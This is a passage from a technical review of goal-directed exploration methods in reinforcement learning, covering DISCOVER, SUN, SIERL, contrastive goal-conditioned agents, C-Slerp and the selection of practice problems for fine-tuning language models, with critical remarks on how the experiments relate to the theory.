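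DISCOVER can't direct the agent toward the target from the start. In the ant maze, the estimated value of getting to the target was low from every known place in the first episodes. It became informative only after the agent had found places nearer the target. From then on, DISCOVER chose most of its goals in the part of the maze that leads to the target, while the other rules kept choosing goals all over the maze. The theorem doesn't count the episodes spent on this initial search.

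### Mazes with two to six dimensions

The point mazes come closest to testing the theorem's main idea, that an agent with a sense of direction doesn't have to search the whole goal space. Diaz-Bone and colleagues generated mazes with two to six dimensions and recorded how many steps each agent took to reach a 10% success rate on the target. They stopped every run at 50 million steps, or 200,000 to 500,000 episodes. DISCOVER solved mazes with up to six dimensions, while the undirected rules eventually succeeded in two dimensions but consistently failed in more than three.

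This is good evidence that direction matters more as dimensions are added. It doesn't test the formula Dd²/κ³, because no experiment varied only the distance to the target, and nobody knows the values of d and κ for a neural network in a maze. The networks also had to learn the features that the theorem takes as given.

The agent seems to need only a rough sense of direction. In another test on the point mazes, Diaz-Bone and colleagues had the agent judge direction by the straight-line distance to the target, and they added random noise to the target's position before each choice. Even with a lot of noise, the agent solved mazes that the undirected rules could not. But this noise averages to zero, while a network's error about a wall can persist for millions of steps.

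They also measured how much knowing the direction to the target in advance would help in the hard ant maze. In one test they replaced the learned estimate V(g, g⋆) with the straight-line distance, and in another with the value function of a point robot already trained in a maze with the same layout. Both made exploration only slightly faster. With the point robot's value function, the agent went around the obstacles and explored only towards the target. The small speedup suggests that, in this maze, the networks learned the direction without much delay.

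### The rule that the experiments used

The version of DISCOVER in these experiments differs from the one in the theorem. It estimates V and σ with six neural networks, called critics. In the main experiments, Diaz-Bone and colleagues also replaced σ(g, g⋆), the uncertainty about the distance from the practice goal to the target, with σ(s₀, g), the uncertainty about the distance from the entrance to the practice goal. The two uncertainty terms then combine, and the score becomes

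α·V(s₀, g) + (1 − α)·V(g, g⋆) + β·σ(s₀, g), with β = 1.

They made this change because σ(g, g⋆) didn't noticeably improve performance at any of the several weights they tried in the two ant mazes. This may be because the critics disagree about the target to a similar extent wherever the agent starts, so the term adds about the same amount to every score.

The change affects which goals the agent picks. Suppose a staircase and a lift lobby are equally easy to reach, and the agent estimates that the target is 15 ± 1 steps from the staircase and 17 ± 6 steps from the lobby. With the original formula, the agent picks the lobby because it might be only 11 steps from the target. The formula in the experiments leaves out this uncertainty, so the agent picks the staircase. With α = 0.15, it also raises the weight on novelty, σ(s₀, g), from 0.15 to 1.

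The proof therefore doesn't apply to the rule that produced the results. An upper confidence bound needs a margin for every uncertain quantity, but the distance to the target, which makes up 85% of the weight at α = 0.15, has no margin of its own. The only remaining optimism is a bonus for places that the agent doesn't yet reach reliably.

Discounting is another difference between the experiments and the theorem. In the theorem, every step towards the target raises the score as long as α is below one half. In the experiments, the critics discount each future step by 1% relative to the one before, so the value of a place n steps away is −100·(1 − 0.99ⁿ), and differences in value between distant places become small. Suppose the target is 200 steps away and α = 0.15. After weighting, a goal ten steps along the shortest route gains about 1.2 in relevance compared with the entrance and loses about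 1.4 in achievability, so the novelty bonus has to make up the difference.

### How hard should practice be?

In the ant mazes, Diaz-Bone and colleagues tried several target success rates for adjusting α. About 50% worked best, and every rate they tried was better than keeping α fixed at 0, where the goals were too hard, or at 0.5, where they were too easy. But the theorem's bound is infinite at both values. They didn't test a fixed α near 0.1, the value suggested by the theorem, so the experiment doesn't show that adjusting α is better than fixing it at a good value.

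The average α over the three kinds of task started at 0, rose to about 0.15 and then fell. Diaz-Bone and colleagues explain the fall by saying that an agent that can reach the target no longer needs to consider achievability. They consider 0.15 a rough match for the theory. The match may be partly a coincidence, since the weights in the experiments multiply discounted values and the novelty term has a different weight.

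Aiming for a fixed success rate can go wrong when moves have random results. *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning, A Study of Reward-Free Autonomous Learning* (Åström, Topp and Malec, 2025) compared three ways of choosing goals: uniformly, by novelty, and by how close the success rate is to an intermediate value. The intermediate-success rule did worst on Frozen Lake, a small grid where a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time. Even a perfect policy can't reach some goals reliably. If the best possible success rate for a goal is near the intermediate value, the agent keeps practising that goal after mastering it.

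DISCOVER wouldn't make exactly this mistake, because it uses the average success rate only to adjust α, not to score individual goals. But it could make a related one if the agent can reach the useful goals at most 30% of the time. With a 50% target, DISCOVER would then keep raising α, and the agent would choose goals closer and closer to the entrance. The tests on Frozen Lake used only four runs per method.

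### SUN: multiplying instead of adding

DISCOVER adds a value and an uncertainty. In SUN, published in September 2026, Yang and colleagues argue that an agent should multiply them. Their score for a goal g is

V(s, g)/n(g),

where n(g) is the number of visits to the area around g and s is the agent's current state. V(s, g) is a discounted measure of reachability between 0 and 1. For a goal that the agent reliably reaches in k steps, it is 0.99ᵏ with a discount of 1% per step.

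They object to adding the two terms because the result depends on the terms' relative scale. Suppose every episode starts in one of several rooms with no doors between them. The agent has visited a corner of its current room, ten steps away, 20 times. It has been in another room only once, when an episode started there. Adding V and 1/n gives 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95 for the corner and 0 + 1 = 1 for the other room, so the agent aims for a place it can't reach. Multiplying them gives 0.045 for the corner and 0 for the other room, so the agent aims for the corner.

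Later in training, adding the two terms has the opposite problem. After 1,000 or 2,000 visits, 1/n is so small that the sum depends almost entirely on V, and the agent picks whatever is closest. With the product, a place with half as many visits as another scores higher if it is less than about 69 steps further away. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the product still trades off the two terms, but the discount factor determines the trade-off, so there is no separate weight to tune.

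SUN can also pick a new goal during an episode if the current goal's estimated value falls below what it was when the agent chose it. This helps when a wrong move traps the robot in a room that it can't leave, because an agent with one goal per episode would waste its remaining steps.

Yang and colleagues compared the methods on small grids, classic control problems such as balancing a pole, and ant, arm and point-maze tasks, with 20 seeds each. They measured the fraction of the goal space that the agent had visited (coverage) and how evenly it had spread its visits. The table shows averages over all of training, so they reflect how early the agent explored as well as how widely. Each figure is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the best quarter and the worst quarter of the runs.

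| Method | Coverage | Evenness of visits |
|---|---|---|
| SUN | 0.860 | 0.891 |
| SUN, adding instead of multiplying | 0.841 | 0.889 |
| SUN, one goal per episode | 0.825 | 0.882 |
| AdaGoal | 0.787 | 0.851 |
| DISCOVER without relevance | 0.742 | 0.827 |
| Random actions | 0.402 | 0.705 |

SUN's lead over DISCOVER is consistent. A SUN run covered more than a DISCOVER run on the same task with probability 0.85. AdaGoal and DISCOVER were about equal by this measure (0.51), although their averages differed.

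Multiplying explains only a small part of SUN's lead over DISCOVER. The version of SUN that adds its two terms has a coverage of 0.841, which is much closer to full SUN than to DISCOVER. SUN also does only slightly worse when it chooses one goal per episode, as DISCOVER does. All versions of SUN count visits, while AdaGoal and DISCOVER rely on disagreement between networks, so the counts may matter more than the multiplication. The scale argument also applies less directly to DISCOVER, because its value and disagreement are in the same unit. Even so, in a task where a car has to swing back and forth to climb a hill, DISCOVER chose mostly goals near the start. Yang and colleagues suspect that its weight on uncertainty was too low for that task.

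These experiments don't show how well DISCOVER finds a target. Yang and colleagues left out its relevance term because their tasks have no target. Without that term, DISCOVER is the same undirected rule that Diaz-Bone and colleagues had already found to be worse than the full method. Coverage is also the wrong measure for a directed method, because an agent that explores efficiently by going almost straight to a distant room leaves most of the building unvisited.

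### SIERL: practising at the frontier

SIERL, the method in *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Sotirchos, Ajanović and Kober, 2026), chooses practice goals by nearly the same three criteria as DISCOVER. It keeps a list of states and actions at the edge of what the agent knows well, and scores each by the estimated cost of reaching it from the start, the estimated cost of going from there to the target, and the number of earlier visits. After reaching its practice goal, a SIERL agent heads for the target, whereas a DISCOVER agent moves at random until the episode ends.

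SIERL first removes places that the agent knows too well. For each state on the route to a place, it calculates n/(n + 1), where n is the number of visits, and multiplies the results. With ten states, the product is 0.35 after nine visits to each and 0.90 after 99 visits to each. SIERL removes any place whose product is above a set threshold. Among the rest, it prefers the more familiar places, so the agent masters one before moving on to the next, whereas DISCOVER gives a bonus to the places it is least sure of reaching.

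Sotirchos and colleagues tested SIERL on small grids with ten seeds. In hallways that require an exact sequence of moves, SIERL did about as well as a method that rewards novelty, and better than HER and ordinary Q-learning. In the longest hallway, it learned to reach the target with every seed. In a grid of four connected rooms, the novelty method was better at reaching the target, but SIERL was the best at reaching random places.

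The agent was clearly worse at reaching the target in the four-room grid when it picked at random from the list instead of using the scores. The scores combine visits and both costs, so this test doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the distance to the target. SIERL counts visits to individual states, which limits it to small discrete problems. Sotirchos and colleagues did not compare it with DISCOVER.

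### Exploring without practice goals

An agent can also explore well while aiming for the target in every episode, as Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) showed on three robot-arm tasks and a spiral maze in *A Single Goal is All You Need*. HER aims for the target in every episode of the DISCOVER experiments too, but does badly, so the difference in results must come from how the agent learns.

Liu and colleagues used contrastive learning, which needs no rewards. One network turns a state and an action into a list of numbers φ(s, a), and another turns a state into a list ψ(s). Training makes the product φ(s, a)·ψ(s′) large if s′ came later in the same episode, and small if s′ is a random state from the records. The agent prefers actions for which φ(s, a)·ψ(g⋆) is large, where g⋆ is the target. It collects data only while aiming for the target, but also trains on other states it has reached.

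An agent that moved at random completed none of the arm tasks in 600,000 episodes. Averaged over five seeds, the contrastive agent first put a lid on a box after 3,197 episodes, moved a block between bins after 9,329 and inserted a peg after 15,895. It also did better than a contrastive agent that practised on a human-designed set of easy and hard goals. Aiming only for the target no longer worked well when Liu and colleagues replaced the two lists of numbers with a single network that takes the state, action and goal together.

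They couldn't explain the exploration. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*. Under an assumption about how training aligns the lists, they prove that the agent acts as if it received a reward of ψ(s)·ψ(g⋆) in state s, so it seeks states that its networks represent as similar to the target. At first the networks represent nearly all states as alike. As the agent explores a region without finding the target, training makes the states there less similar to it, and the agent moves on to other regions. Once the agent has found the target, the states on the successful route become more similar to it, and the agent repeats that route.

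The effect is similar to optimism, since the agent treats unexplored places as possible locations of the target until it has visited them. Bastankhah and colleagues got the same behaviour without neural networks, using tables of numbers in a four-room maze and in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, as long as the tables had low rank, which means that a few shared features describe all the states. Shared features also let an agent in a linear bandit learn about options it hasn't tried. But Bastankhah and colleagues prove only which way training pushes the similarity, and they don't bound the number of episodes the agent needs.

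Practice goals can still help such an agent. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (Park, Son and colleagues, 2026) adds waypoints to contrastive learning. Every few steps, its method, C-Slerp, uses the lists of numbers to estimate how many stages lie between the agent and the target, interpolates waypoints between them, and aims for the furthest one that seems reachable. The waypoints are points in the space of the lists, so they don't have to be places the agent has visited, whereas DISCOVER can choose only from its record.

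In two large ant mazes with a single target at the most distant spot, C-Slerp had a higher success rate than all five methods it was tested against. Three of those, including a version of HER, never reached the target, while plain contrastive learning sometimes did. The number of waypoints has to suit the distance, since with a fixed number the agent made little progress on stacking eight cubes and did worse in an ant maze. Both teams took their ant mazes from the same software library, but Park and colleagues did not include DISCOVER in their comparison, so it remains unclear which method reaches a distant target sooner.

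### Practice problems for language models

Diaz-Bone and colleagues suggested mathematics and programming as the next test for directed practice because the range of possible problems is very large. Their scoring rule is hard to apply there because training several copies of a large critic takes a lot of computation. *Learning on the Job* (Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues, 2025) kept the idea of practising on tasks related to the target but replaced the scoring rule.

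The model receives a set of target problems and a collection of about 265,000 other problems whose answers a program can check. The selection method SIFT picks practice problems from the collection that are close to the targets in the model's internal representation but not too similar to one another. The model attempts these problems, and reinforcement learning strengthens the approaches that lead to correct answers. SIFT selects the problems before training begins, so the practice set doesn't change as the model improves. In an extension, Hübotter and colleagues also chose problems of suitable difficulty, which sped up learning in weaker models.

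The comparison used 1,000 selected problems and 1,000 random ones. The table shows the percentage of target problems that Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, solved in one attempt.

| Target problems | Before training | Random practice | Selected practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 23.3 | 38.3 | 41.7 |
| CodeElo (competitive programming) | 13.7 | 22.7 | 29.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, problems since February 2025 | 20.6 | 26.0 | 27.3 |

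More than half of each gain came from practice on random problems. Selection added the most in competitive programming. In mathematics it added 3.4 points, or about one of the 30 AIME questions. Hübotter and colleagues report each model's best score during training, measured on the target problems, so all the trained scores are somewhat too high.

The trained models did best on the kind of problem they had prepared for and much worse on unrelated ones. For AIME, separate training for each of the 30 questions worked better than one practice set for all of them, but separate training for biology, physics and chemistry questions made almost no difference.

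To guard against leaked answers, Hübotter and colleagues removed practice problems that overlapped with the targets. They also found that the standard test software for two programming benchmarks, including CodeElo, put some of the hidden test cases into the prompt, so they deleted all examples from those prompts. Because they couldn't check Qwen's original training data, they included LiveCodeBench problems released since February 2025.

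The fixed collection of problems limits this method, because a language model can run out of useful problems before it reaches its target, whereas a DISCOVER agent adds new places to its record by exploring. With a stronger model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, random practice did slightly better than selected practice on AIME 2025, and selected practice brought no gain on a set of science questions. Another method did better on mathematics with that model, averaging 69.5% against 64.8%. It trains directly on the target problems and treats the model's own most common answer as correct, so it needs no collection, but it works only where answers are short enough to compare. Hübotter and colleagues suggest that models could write their own practice problems.
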